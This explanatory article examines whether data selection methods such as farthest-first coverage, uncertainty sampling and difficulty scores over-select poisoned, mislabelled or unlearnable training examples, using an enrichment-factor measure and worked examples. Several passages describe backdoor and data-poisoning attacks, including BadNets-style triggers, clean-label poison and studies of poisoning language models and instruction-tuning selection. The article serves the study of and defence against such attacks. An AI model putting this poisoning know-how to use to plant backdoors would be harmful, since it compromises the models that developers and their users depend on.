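# Do Novelty-Seeking Data Selection Methods Prefer Poisoned or Anomalous Examples?

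## What does it mean for a selection method to prefer bad data?

Data selection is the stage of building a machine-learning model when a developer chooses which of the available examples the model will learn from. An example is a single training item, such as a photograph, a document, or a question paired with an answer. It often has a label, which is the output the model should learn to give for it. The full set of available examples is the pool, and the number or fraction of them that the developer can use is the budget. Most pools are far too large for a person to read through, so developers use a selector, which is any rule that scores or compares the examples and keeps some of them.

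Many data selection methods are novelty-seeking, meaning they favour examples that seem likely to add something new. These examples may differ from those already chosen, or the current model's predictions on them may be uncertain or wrong. Bad data can look new in the same ways. A photograph with the wrong label causes errors, a corrupted file resembles little else in the pool, and an example altered by an attacker may contain a pattern that appears nowhere else. A selector that responds to these signals could fill a small training set with the worst part of a large pool. It could also leave bad examples out, if models learn them quickly.

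### Why developers select data

Labeling is often the main constraint. For example, annotating a speech recording word by word can take ten times as long as the recording, and annotating the individual speech sounds can take 400 times as long, or nearly seven hours for a single minute (Settles, 2010, *Active Learning Literature Survey*). Where labels already exist, the constraint may be computation. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) cites training time, memory, energy use and the strict storage limits of some devices as reasons to train on a small subset.

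Developers also select data because some of it is poor. This matters especially in instruction tuning, where a language model trains further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, expect good selection to discard mislabelled or mismatched pairs, give more weight to hard, rare and unique examples, and make training faster. The first two goals can conflict, because an error often looks like a hard, rare example.

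### The families of selector

Qin and colleagues describe selection as a function that scores each example, combined with a sampling rule that turns the scores into a subset within the budget. The simplest rule takes the highest-scoring examples until the budget runs out. Another draws examples at random, with probability proportional to their scores. Because the top-score rule selects only examples above a cut-off, it can favor a group of bad examples with a mediocre average score, provided that enough of them score above the cut-off.

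**Random sampling** gives every example the same chance of being selected. It requires no model or distance calculations, and it favours no class or level of difficulty. Moser and colleagues note that it often performs competitively because large datasets contain so much repetition, but that it tends to fall behind when selecting less than about a tenth of the pool.

**Quality filtering** keeps examples that a classifier, a hand-written rule or a language model rates as good. For instruction data, "good" usually means a clear instruction with a correct, coherent and relevant response. An example doesn't score higher for being unusual, but it may score higher for features that the filter wrongly counts as quality.

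**Coverage selection**, also called diversity selection, works in a feature space, where a model turns each example into a list of numbers so that similar examples lie close together. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of active learning with language models, describes diversity as how different an example is from those already selected. The standard method, k-center greedy, starts with a few chosen examples and repeatedly adds the remaining example that is farthest from its nearest chosen neighbour.

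Some methods use the same feature space but favour typical examples over strange ones. Herding, for instance, chooses examples so that the average of the subset matches the average of the pool. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) groups diversity and representativeness together, but only the search for diversity is novelty-seeking.

**Uncertainty selection** uses the probabilities that the current model assigns to the possible labels. Let p₁ be the highest of these probabilities and p₂ the second highest. Settles gives three common scores:

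- Least confidence: 1 − p₁. The selector takes the examples with the largest values.
- Margin: p₁ − p₂. The selector takes the smallest values.
- Entropy: −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where the sum runs over all the labels. The selector takes the largest values.

With two labels, all three select the example whose probabilities are closest to 0.5. With more labels, they can disagree. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 to three labels for one photograph, and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 for another. The margin is 0.01 for the first and 0.10 for the second, so margin selection takes the first. Least confidence gives scores of 0.50 and 0.60, and entropy (with natural logarithms) gives about 0.74 and 1.09, so both select the second. None of the three formulas uses the true label.

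**Difficulty selection** uses information from training, and its usual scores require the label. A forgetting score counts how often the model goes from classifying an example correctly to getting it wrong. GraNd (gradient norm) measures how strongly an example would change the model's parameters. EL2N approximates GraNd with less computation by averaging the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the given label across models. Moser and colleagues warn that outliers with extreme scores can dominate a selection made with GraNd or EL2N.

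| Selector | What it favours | Needs the label? | Needs a model trained on the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Nothing | No | No |
| Quality filtering | Examples that a judge rates as good | Often, as when it rates a response | Not usually |
| Coverage selection | Examples far from those already chosen | No | No, though it needs a feature space |
| Uncertainty selection | Examples with unsure predictions | No | Yes |
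| Difficulty selection | High loss, large gradients, frequent forgetting | Yes | Yes |

### Active learning and coreset selection

Novelty-seeking selectors appear in two main settings. One is active learning, where the developer starts with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool. A model trains on the labelled set and makes predictions for the pool. The selector, which this literature calls an acquisition function, ranks the pool and sends the top candidates to an oracle, usually a human annotator. The newly labelled examples join the training set, and the cycle repeats. According to *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), it usually stops when the labelling budget runs out or the model's performance levels off. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, each round adds 100 documents.

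Uncertainty selection can substantially outperform random sampling. Settles reports a test in which a classifier had to tell messages about baseball from messages about hockey. After 30 new labels, the classifier reached 81% accuracy with uncertainty selection and 73% with random sampling. But the same survey also cites studies in which active learning needed more labels than random sampling did.

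A coreset is a small subset chosen so that training on it approximates training on the whole dataset. Coreset selection usually starts from labeled data, and it often involves first training a model on all of that data, at least briefly, to compute the scores. Active learning uses many of the same scoring formulas, such as entropy.

However, the formulas measure different things in active learning and coreset selection. In active learning, the label is unknown and the model has not trained on the candidate, so high entropy means the example is unlike what the model has learned to handle. In coreset selection, the label is usually known and the model has usually trained on the candidate, perhaps many times, so high entropy means the example has stayed hard despite training. An odd example that models learn quickly could score high in active learning and low in coreset selection.

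Whether a method uses the label matters just as much. For example, a model might assign a clear picture of a cat, mislabelled "dog", probabilities of 0.98 for "cat", 0.01 for "dog" and 0.01 for "horse". The entropy is about 0.11, out of a maximum of about 1.10 for three labels, so uncertainty selection would skip the picture. The EL2N score is about 1.94 out of a possible 2, so difficulty selection would choose it early. With the correct label, the same picture would have an EL2N score close to zero.

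### Rare examples, errors and attacks

An outlier is an example far from, or unlike, most of the data, whether or not it is useful. Some outliers are rare, useful examples, such as a scan showing an uncommon disease or a photograph of an unusual vehicle on the road. Deleting every outlier would also remove these examples, which are much of the reason for seeking novelty.

An unlearnable example contains no pattern that would help a model with new inputs. It may be a blank image, a garbled recording, or a question whose answer depends on information missing from the input. Settles gives the standard division of expected error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the variation in the true label once the input is known, and neither a better model nor more training data will reduce it. In an extreme case from 1992, Lang and Baum ran an experiment in which a program generated images of handwritten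 characters and asked people to label them. Many of the images were hybrids that contained no recognisable symbol, so an annotator's answer would teach the model very little.

A label error is a wrong label on an input that may itself be perfectly clear. A labelled dataset may contain thousands of these errors before selection begins, so a selector can favour or avoid them. In active learning, the pool is unlabelled and errors arise only when annotators label the selected inputs. Selection can therefore influence label errors only indirectly, by sending annotators inputs that they find hard to judge.

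The remaining kinds of bad data involve an attacker. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a test input modified so that a trained model misclassifies it or otherwise misbehaves. The change is often too slight for a person to notice. By this definition, adversarial examples target models that have already been trained, but they can still reach a training pool, for instance when a developer collects inputs from a deployed system to retrain it. They are not always harmful there. In adversarial training, developers add them on purpose, with correct labels, to make the model more robust.

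A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has added or altered to change what the model learns. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu et al., 2025) sorts attacks by goal. Some lower the model's overall performance, and others change its predictions on a few specific inputs. Backdoor attacks plant a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. In BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers, the trigger was a small patch in the picture. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to the attacker's target class.

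Poison can also be dirty-label, with a wrong label as in BadNets, or clean-label, where the attacker changes only the input and a human would judge the label correct. NIST notes that clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples but are based on more realistic assumptions about what attackers can do. Those assumptions are particularly realistic in active learning, where Zhi and colleagues assume that trustworthy annotators supply the labels and the attacker can change only the unlabelled inputs. One of the two clean-label methods they test makes its poison from adversarial examples, so those two categories can overlap.

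Researchers usually judge a backdoor by its attack success rate, the fraction of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor, since the model may behave normally on every input without the trigger. But the attack success rate doesn't measure whether a selector prefers poisoned examples, because a selector can keep poisoned examples without the trained model learning the backdoor. We can measure that preference by counting the poisoned and clean examples the selector kept.

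### Survival rate and enrichment factor

Suppose a pool contains N examples, m of which are bad, and the selector keeps k examples for the training set. The budget fraction is b = k/N, and the bad-data rate is r = m/N. The survival rate S is the fraction of the bad examples that the selector keeps.

The survival rate alone does not reveal a preference, because a generous budget lets most things through. The enrichment factor E corrects for this. It is the share of bad examples in the selected set divided by their share in the pool. The selected set holds Sm bad examples out of k, so

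E = (Sm/k) ÷ (m/N) = SN/k = S/b.

A value of 1 means that the selector picks bad examples at the same rate as random sampling would on average. Values above 1 mean it over-selects them, and values below 1 mean it under-selects them. A survival rate of 60% gives E = 1.2, a mild preference, when the budget is half the pool, but E = 12 when the budget is 5%.

E cannot exceed 1/b, because S cannot exceed 1. It also cannot exceed 1/r, because the selected set cannot be more than 100% bad. Most experiments use far fewer bad examples than there are places in the budget, so 1/b is the lower limit. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a selector that reached this limit. With a 15% budget, it kept all 93 poisoned records, for an E of 6.67.

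The ceilings make it risky to compare values of E across budgets. E = 2 means that the method selected every bad example if the budget is half the pool, but only 2% of them if the budget is 1% of the pool.

A second form of the equation brings in the clean data. Write S_p for the survival rate of the poison (or of any other bad data) and S_c for that of everything else. The selector keeps mS_p bad examples and (N − m)S_c clean ones, and together these fill the budget. Dividing by N gives b = rS_p + (1 − r)S_c, and therefore

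E = S_p / (rS_p + (1 − r)S_c).

E is therefore above 1 exactly when bad examples survive at a higher rate than clean ones. When bad data are very rare, E is close to S_p/S_c.

If a pool of 100,000 examples contains 1,000 poisoned ones and the budget is 10,000 examples, then r is 1% and b is 10%. A random sample would contain 100 poisoned examples on average. Because the sample is drawn without replacement, the number follows a hypergeometric distribution, with a standard deviation of about 9. Most random samples would contain roughly 80 to 120 poisoned examples.

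Suppose that a selector keeps half of the poison. Then 500 of the 10,000 selected examples, or 5%, are poisoned, and E = 0.5/0.1 = 5. The other 9,500 are clean, so S_c is 9,500/99,000, or about 9.6%, and the second form of the equation also gives 5. The excess over random sampling is more than 40 standard deviations, so luck cannot explain it. Luck is harder to rule out in small experiments. If the pool had only ten poisoned examples and the budget were still 10%, a random sample would contain three or more of them, and so have an E of at least 3, about 7% of the time.

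Studies report these quantities in different ways. Zhi and colleagues give the percentage of poisoned examples selected, S, which readers must divide by the budget to get E. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, give the poisoning rates of the pool and the coreset, so E is the coreset's rate divided by the pool's. They do not force the coreset to have equal numbers from each class, because that can bring in more poison from the class the attacker targets. A selector may therefore have a high E only because it favours that class. Comparing it with a random sample that has the same mix of classes would separate this effect from a preference for the poison itself.

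Isolating a selector's effect requires comparing its subset with a random subset of the same size, because any method that discards 90% of the pool is likely to remove many poisoned examples. In the worked example, the selector with an E of 5 keeps 500 of the pool's 1,000 poisoned examples. That is half the exposure of training on the entire pool, but about five times that of a random subset of 10,000, which would contain about 100.

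The drop from 1,000 to 500 poisoned examples still matters for how much harm follows, even though their share of the training set has risen from 1% to 5%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a language model stays roughly the same however large the dataset is, so a low percentage doesn't guarantee safety.

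## Do coverage and diversity methods pick outliers?

Coverage selection often picks outliers. Its standard method, k-center greedy, tends to do so because it repeatedly picks the example farthest from those already selected. Bad examples can fill most of the budget if they are far from everything, including each other, but if they are nearly identical, the method may select only one.

### Farthest-first selection

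The k-center problem is to choose k points from the pool, called centers, that minimise the covering radius, which is the greatest distance from any point in the pool to its nearest center. Finding the best centers is too slow for large pools, so developers usually use k-center greedy, also known as farthest-first selection, which Gonzalez published in 1985. It scores each remaining point by its distance from the nearest selected point, then selects the point with the highest score.

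Sener and Savarese (2017) used the method to choose images for labelling in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They explain that the resulting covering radius is at most twice the smallest possible.

Suppose an outlier is at distance D from its nearest neighbour, and all the ordinary points are less than D from one another. Once the method has selected one ordinary point, every other ordinary point scores less than D. The outlier scores at least D, so the method selects it next. A better search would also select it, because any set of centers with a covering radius below D must include the outlier. No other point is close enough to cover it.

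A small pool illustrates the effect on bad data. It has 90 ordinary points, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and 10 bad points. Selection starts from an ordinary point near 0.5 and stops at 10 points. A random sample of that size would contain one bad point on average.

In the first case, the bad points are spread out at 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. The method selects the point at 50, then the one at 25. Every remaining bad point stays at least 4 away from the nearest selected point, while no ordinary point is much more than 0.5 away. The method therefore selects nine bad points after the starting point, leaving out only the one at 5. The selected set is 90% bad and the pool is 10% bad, so E = 9.

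If all ten bad points are instead at 5, within 0.001 of each other, the method again selects a bad point right after the starting point. The other nine are then at most 0.001 from a selected point, much less than the gap of about 0.011 between neighbouring ordinary points, so the remaining eight places go to ordinary points. One selected point in ten is bad, so E = 1.

With a larger budget, E is even lower for the tight group. The method would select all 90 ordinary points before taking a second bad one, so a budget of 50 gives E = 0.2. In general, a tight, distant group of m bad examples in a pool of N contributes one example to a selection of k, so E = N/(km). This is above 1 only if the budget is so small that a random sample would contain less than one bad example on average. Several tight groups, far from each other, would contribute about one example each, so the number of bad examples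 selected would depend more on the number of groups than on how many bad examples the pool contains.

Poisoned examples that share a backdoor trigger may lie close together in feature space, especially if the features come from a model that has learned the trigger. Farthest-first selection would then keep few of them. If the trigger barely changes the features, each poisoned image will lie near the clean image it was made from, and E should be close to 1. If an attacker varied the poisoned examples enough to scatter them, the developer would lose the protection that a tight group gives.

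### Other ways to spread out a selection

Distance-squared sampling draws points at random instead of always taking the farthest one. It is the starting step of k-means++, a clustering method, and it draws each new point with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest selected point. In the small pool, the first draw after the starting point is bad about 99.9% of the time if the bad points are scattered, and 96% of the time if they form a tight group. After the method draws one member of the tight group, the chance that the next draw is another member is about one in a million.

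Large pools dilute this effect. If a pool has a million ordinary points between 0 and 1 and a single outlier at 5, and selection starts from a point at 0.5, farthest-first selection would certainly take the outlier next. Distance-squared sampling would take it with a probability of only 0.024%, because the ordinary points have a much larger total squared distance from the starting point. That is still about 240 times its chance in a uniform random draw.

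A determinantal point process also draws a random set, but it makes similar examples unlikely to appear together. The probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of a matrix of similarities between its members. For two examples with similarity s, between 0 and 1, the determinant is 1 − s², so two identical examples never appear together. If a pool contains 99 identical examples and one completely unlike them, the process includes the dissimilar example with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/100. *Determinantal Point Processes for Coresets* (Tremblay, Barthelmé and Amblard, 2018) proves that, in the limit, one version of the process samples from every cluster, even when some clusters are much smaller than others. This helps preserve rare, useful groups, but it would equally preserve a small group of bad examples.

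Sensitivity sampling comes from the theory of coresets. An example's sensitivity is the largest share of the total loss that it could account for under any setting of the model's parameters:

σᵢ = max over θ of f(xᵢ, θ) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, θ)

Here f(xᵢ, θ) is the loss on example i with parameters θ. Tremblay and colleagues note that a higher sensitivity informally means a more outlying example, so drawing examples in proportion to their sensitivity over-selects outliers. The method corrects for this by giving each selected example a weight inversely proportional to its chance of selection. An outlier that is 50 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling gets one-fiftieth of the weight. On average, bad examples therefore have the same total influence in the weighted coreset as in the pool. A developer who trained on the selected examples without the weights would lose this correction, and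 E would then be a fair guide to the excess.

BADGE, an active learning method from *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (2019), combines coverage with uncertainty. It applies distance-squared sampling to gradients instead of ordinary features. Since the true label is unknown, BADGE treats the model's predicted label as correct and computes the gradient that training on it would produce in the model's last layer. *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (2020) gives the formula. The gradient has one block for each possible label i:

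(pᵢ − 1[i is the predicted label]) × h(x)

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of label i, the bracket equals 1 for the predicted label and 0 for the others, and h(x) is the model's internal representation of the example. The gradient is about 0.02 times as long as h(x) when the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and about 0.73 times as long when they are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30.

All confidently classified examples therefore end up close together near zero, and BADGE rarely selects them. A strange image that the model confidently misclassifies would usually be among them, even if it is far from everything else in ordinary feature space. BADGE is more likely to select strange images when the model is unsure about them.

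### Ignoring a set number of outliers

The simplest fix is to let k-center leave some points uncovered. Pietracaprina, Pucci and Soldà (2020) explain in *Coreset-based Strategies for Robust Center-type Problems* that a few distant points can dominate the usual objective, because it depends on the maximum distance from any point to its nearest center, and that these points are often data collection errors. The robust version ignores the z points farthest from their centers when calculating the covering radius.

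The result then depends on z. In the small pool with scattered bad points, a perfect solver that could ignore ten points would place every center among the ordinary points, giving an E of 0. If it could ignore only five, it would have to select the other five bad points, giving an E of 5.

Sener and Savarese's core-set method can ignore some outliers, but only up to one ten-thousandth of the unlabelled pool. In a pool of 50,000 images, it could ignore five. If 1% of those images were scattered outliers, the method would still have to cover the other 495. The full method was slightly more accurate than plain farthest-first selection on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. But it also used a more exact search for the centers, so the comparison does not show whether the outlier allowance helped.

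An exact search is slow. *Greedy Strategy Works for k-Center Clustering with Outliers and Coreset Construction* (Ding, Yu and Wang, 2019) offers a faster alternative. Because the farthest point "is very likely to be an outlier", the method finds the farthest (1 + ε)z points at each step and selects one of them at random. Here z is the expected number of outliers and ε is a small margin. At most z of these points are outliers, so the chance of selecting an ordinary point is at least ε/(1 + ε), which is one half when ε = 1.

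The method guarantees good coverage of all but a limited number of points, but it doesn't guarantee that the selected set is free of outliers. It also needs a reasonable estimate of z, and an attacker can make that estimate wrong. *Randomized Greedy Algorithms and Composable Coreset for k-Center Clustering with Outliers* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2023) notes that an attacker may inject outliers anywhere in the space. If there were more than (1 + ε)z of them, they could make up the entire set from which the method draws.

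### Covering most of the data instead of all of it

Measuring coverage by the greatest distance is a deeper problem. Sener and Savarese justify this measure with a bound on the average loss over the pool. The loss is at most a multiple of the covering radius plus a small sampling term, provided that the model fits the selected examples perfectly and the probability of each label changes only gradually across the feature space.

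In a pool of 50,000, a single outlier has only 1/50,000 of the weight in this bound's average loss, however far away it is, but it can determine the covering radius. Minimising the radius may therefore mean using part of the budget on an example that hardly affects the average loss.

ProbCover, which Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, introduced, fixes the radius and tries to cover as much of the data as possible. Each selected point covers everything within a distance δ. The method repeatedly selects the point that would cover the most examples not yet covered. The corresponding bound applies to a classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest selected example:

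error ≤ (1 − P(C)) + (1 − π(δ))

P(C) is the fraction of the data within δ of a selected point. The purity π(δ) is the fraction of points whose neighbours within δ all share their label. In a dataset of N points, leaving one outlier uncovered lowers P(C) by only 1/N, so selecting it gains little. Requiring P(C) = 1 and minimizing δ would turn the problem back into k-center. In Yehuda and colleagues' example of 600 points in a plane, k-center with a budget of five selects only outliers, while ProbCover selects points from dense regions.

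TypiClust, introduced in *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022), looks directly for typical examples. It defines typicality as the inverse of an example's average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours. The method divides the pool into clusters, finds the largest ones that contain no labelled example, and selects the most typical example from each.

Results from these methods on the small pool show that accounting for density does not always keep out bad data. For the values of E below, randomised farthest-first selection uses z = 10 and ε = 1, TypiClust uses ten k-means clusters, and ProbCover uses δ = 0.05 and breaks ties by choosing the lowest point.

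| Selector | E, scattered bad points | E, tight group of bad points |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1 on average | 1 on average |
| Farthest-first selection | 9 | 1 |
| Randomised farthest-first selection | 3.7 on average | 1 on average |
| TypiClust | 9 | 1 |
| ProbCover | 0 | 1 |

TypiClust fails on the scattered points because of its clustering step. K-means puts nearly every distant point in a cluster of its own, where it is the most typical member because it is the only one. A minimum cluster size would prevent this.

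ProbCover ignores the scattered points but selects a member of the tight group first, because a ball of radius 0.05 can cover all ten members of the group but at most nine ordinary points. Covering probability mass therefore protects against isolated examples but not against bad examples that are numerous and similar.

The choice of δ also matters. With δ = 0.1, ProbCover's first six selections would cover all the ordinary points and its last four would be scattered bad points, so E would be 4. This fits Yehuda and colleagues' finding that smaller values of δ work better as the budget grows.

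On real images, the better method depends on how many images the model trains on. Yehuda and colleagues tested ProbCover and k-center on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. ProbCover did better when selecting the first 100 images. When the model had already trained on 5,000 images and the selector added another 5,000, k-center did better than both ProbCover and random selection.

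Hacohen and colleagues explain this change with a model in which some regions of the data are easier to learn than others. Early in training, examples from the easy regions reduce error fastest. Once the classifier has nearly learned those regions, examples from the harder ones become more useful. They report that a classifier trained on ten labelled CIFAR-10 images chosen by TypiClust, plus the rest of the images without labels, reached 93.2% accuracy, a 39.4% improvement over random selection.

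Atypical examples can be useful at high budgets. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) reversed TypiClust to choose the least typical example each time, and this beat random selection when the budget was large. But standard image datasets are already heavily curated, so an atypical image in them is often a real picture with a correct label. This rule could be much less useful in a pool where most atypical examples are junk.

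*VC-Dimension of Distance-Ball Classifiers in Geometric Machine Learning* (2026) cites companion work in which ProbCover, a covering method, selected more informative examples when it measured distance with a Fermat metric. This metric counts paths through dense regions as shorter.

### Novelty scores for instruction data

Density matters in a different way in NovelSum, a diversity score for instruction data by Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*. They argue that small differences are more informative in dense areas, such as mathematics and code, where many examples have similar meanings. Their selector, NovelSelect, repeatedly adds the candidate x with the highest novelty:

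v(x) = Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ) × √σ(xⱼ) × d(x, xⱼ)

The sum runs over the examples xⱼ that the method has already selected, and the nearest one has rank 1. The density σ(xⱼ) is the inverse of the total distance from xⱼ to its ten nearest neighbours in the pool.

The density in this formula is that of the selected example, not the candidate. Isolation therefore does not lower a candidate's score, and an isolated candidate scores particularly high if it is far from selected examples in dense regions. In the small pool with scattered bad points, using ordinary distance on the line, NovelSelect picks nine bad points, the same number as farthest-first selection. The distances it uses in practice have an upper limit, so real outliers could not dominate quite as much. Yang and colleagues suggest that including the candidate's own density may be reasonable, but leave this for future work.

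Their experiments also show how developers can avoid the problem by filtering the data before selection. The researchers noticed that short examples were often low quality and tended to be outliers, so they removed every example shorter than 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). They also removed examples that were mostly not in English or numbers. This cut the pool from about 506,000 examples to 396,000.

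After this filtering, farthest-first selection beat random selection. Yang and colleagues trained models on 10,000 selected examples and summed their standardised scores on two instruction-following tests. With LLaMA-3-8B, farthest-first selection scored 1.31, random selection 1.20 and NovelSelect 1.55. With Qwen-2.5-7B, farthest-first selection scored 1.45 and random selection 0.87. These results support using coverage selection on a pool that has already lost many of its worst outliers, but they don't show how it would have performed on the original pool.

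### Clustering and near-duplicate removal

Developers can also increase diversity by dividing a pool into clusters and taking the same number of examples from each. In one comparison, Yang and colleagues divided the 396,000 examples into 1,000 clusters, so selecting 10,000 examples means taking ten from each cluster. The average cluster has 396 examples, of which about 2.5% are selected. A cluster of 40 also contributes ten, which gives a selection rate of 25% and an E of about 10.

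The enrichment factor for a cluster is the average cluster size divided by that cluster's size, provided that it has enough members to fill its quota. The method could therefore heavily over-select a tight group of bad examples that forms its own small cluster, even though farthest-first selection might take only one of them. The method would under-select the same examples if they were spread across large clusters.

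Near-duplicate removal keeps one example from each group of very similar ones, so it would reduce 40 nearly identical poisoned documents to one. It leaves scattered outliers untouched, and their share of the data rises as repeated ordinary examples are removed. If scattered outliers made up 1% of a pool and deduplication removed half of the ordinary examples, the outliers would make up almost 2% of what remained, for an E of about 2. Running deduplication before clustering would stop a group of near-copies from filling a cluster's quota, but an attacker could avoid this by making each document different.

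These enrichment factors are calculated from the selection rules, not from outlier rates measured in web-scale data. Measuring those rates would require identifying bad examples in a sample of the original pool and counting how many remain after each step.

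## Do uncertainty and difficulty methods pick unlearnable or mislabelled examples?

A large share of the examples that uncertainty selection picks can be ones the model cannot learn, and some difficulty scores pick mislabelled examples far more often than random sampling would. Both problems arise in ordinary data, without an attacker. They vary by score, though, and forgetting counts can pick mislabelled examples slightly less often than random sampling would.

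### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty arises when a model has not seen enough similar examples, and labelling more of them reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the answers, and more data cannot reduce it. Some questions also have a clear answer but are beyond a particular model's ability, such as a question about the words on a sign when the model cannot read text in images.

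Least confidence, margin and entropy cannot distinguish these cases because they use only the model's final probabilities. A 50–50 prediction gets the same score whatever the reason for it.

Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, tries to isolate the epistemic part. It compares the predictions of several models, or of one model run several times with different parts switched off at random. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, give a formula that amounts to:

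BALD(x) = H[average prediction] − average of H[each model's prediction]

Here H is the entropy. If two models both give each of two labels a probability of 0.5, both terms are 0.69, so BALD is 0. If one model instead gives the first label 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but each model's own entropy is only 0.06, so BALD is about 0.64. In principle, BALD therefore skips a question whose answer is random if all the models give the labels equal probability. But models trained on few such questions may confidently predict different labels, and BALD would then select those questions.

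A wrong label changes an example's score only if the score is calculated from the label. In the earlier example of a cat labelled "dog", the wrong label raises the loss (minus the logarithm of the label's probability) from about 0.02 to 4.6 but leaves the entropy unchanged.

A large loss does not prove that a label is wrong, because the example may be correctly labelled but come from an underrepresented group that the model has not yet trained on (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*).

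### Visual question answering

The best-known evidence on unlearnable examples comes from *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021). The paper compared eight selection strategies on visual question answering, in which a model answers written questions about images. The strategies were random sampling, least confidence, entropy, entropy averaged over several runs of the model, BALD, and three versions of core-set selection, which measured distance using the image, the question or both.

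The study tested five models, from logistic regression to LXMERT, a large pretrained network, on four datasets. Two were small sets about sports and food, with 4,000 to 5,000 questions and 20 possible answers each. The others were VQA-2, with a pool of 400,000 questions, and GQA, with 900,000. Each model started with 5% to 50% of the pool, and each round added another 10%, using the datasets' existing labels instead of an annotator.

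No strategy reliably beat random sampling. Least-confidence sampling did slightly better with one model on the sports questions, but with LXMERT the active learning methods did worse than random, though core-set selection was too slow to run. On VQA-2, training on the whole pool instead of half of it raised accuracy by only 2%, which suggested that the data might be the problem.

The researchers drew dataset maps. A model trains on the entire labelled pool for several epochs, or passes through the data, and the map records the probability it gives each example's correct answer in each epoch. The vertical axis shows the average of these probabilities, called confidence, and the horizontal axis shows how much they vary, measured by their standard deviation. For example, probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 have an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.27, which is typical of an example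 that the model gradually learns. An example whose probabilities stay near 0.05 appears in the bottom left corner.

Between 25% and 30% of the examples were in that corner, which means the model never learned them. Karamcheti and colleagues also divided the examples by average confidence into easy (at least 0.75), medium (0.5 to 0.75), hard (0.25 to 0.5) and impossible (below 0.25). Active learning selected a large proportion of impossible examples in the early rounds and moved to easier ones only as the impossible ones ran out. Random sampling selected each kind in proportion to its share of the pool.

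The unlearned examples made up at least a quarter of the pool, so their enrichment factor could not exceed 4, and even a modest preference for them could fill much of a training set.

### Collective outliers

These examples were collective outliers, groups whose members resemble each other but differ from the rest of the data. In VQA-2, one group required reading text in the image, as in "What is the first word on the black car?" Another required outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol. The groups in GQA included underspecified questions with several possible answers and questions that required multi-step reasoning. When the researchers checked 100 random hard-to-learn examples from the two datasets, all belonged to groups like these.

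Uncertainty methods selected such questions because the models' predictions stayed uncertain, and BALD did so because the models' answers varied. Core-set selection also kept choosing them, even though its farthest-first rule takes only one example from a tight group. Karamcheti and colleagues explain that the questions looked different from the labelled data and that the models never learned to represent them well. Labelling some of them therefore did not make the others look more like the labelled data.

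The researchers then multiplied each example's confidence by its variability and removed the examples with the lowest products. After they removed half of the pool, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random sampling to reach the same accuracy. The advantage was smaller when they removed 25%, and smaller still at 10%.

This is good evidence that the composition of the pool caused much of the failure, but the test also removed examples that weren't outliers. If 25% to 30% of the examples were hard to learn, they could make up at most 60% of the half that was removed. The product is also low for very easy examples, because the models' confidence in them hardly varies. An example with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 has a product of about 0.03, compared with 0.16 for the gradually learned example above. Some of the gain may therefore have come from removing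 examples that the models would have learned anyway.

The method can also only diagnose the problem, not filter the data in practice, because drawing the map requires labels for the whole pool. The outliers were mostly real questions with real answers, and Karamcheti and colleagues report that labelling errors were too rare to explain them. A model that could read text in images might learn a lot from the questions about signs and cars, so whether an example is unlearnable depends partly on the model.

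### Natural language inference

Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on text. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They pooled 20,000 examples from each of three datasets, SNLI, ANLI and WANLI. The language model RoBERTa-large started with 500 labelled examples and received 500 more in each of seven rounds.

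Again, no method consistently beat random sampling. But BALD and an entropy method started with easy examples and moved towards hard and impossible ones, the reverse of the order in visual question answering. Snijders and colleagues suggest that a model trained on so few examples is poorly calibrated, so its early confidence is a poor guide to difficulty. The visual experiments started with much larger sets, of 40,000 examples or more in the VQA-2 results that Karamcheti and colleagues highlight. A selection method may need a fairly competent model to find the examples that the model will never learn.

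Removing the quarter of the pool with the lowest products helped the uncertainty methods. On MNLI, a test set from a source outside the pool, the entropy method's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 77.8%, while random sampling stayed at about 74%. But BALD remained below random sampling on ANLI, and many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

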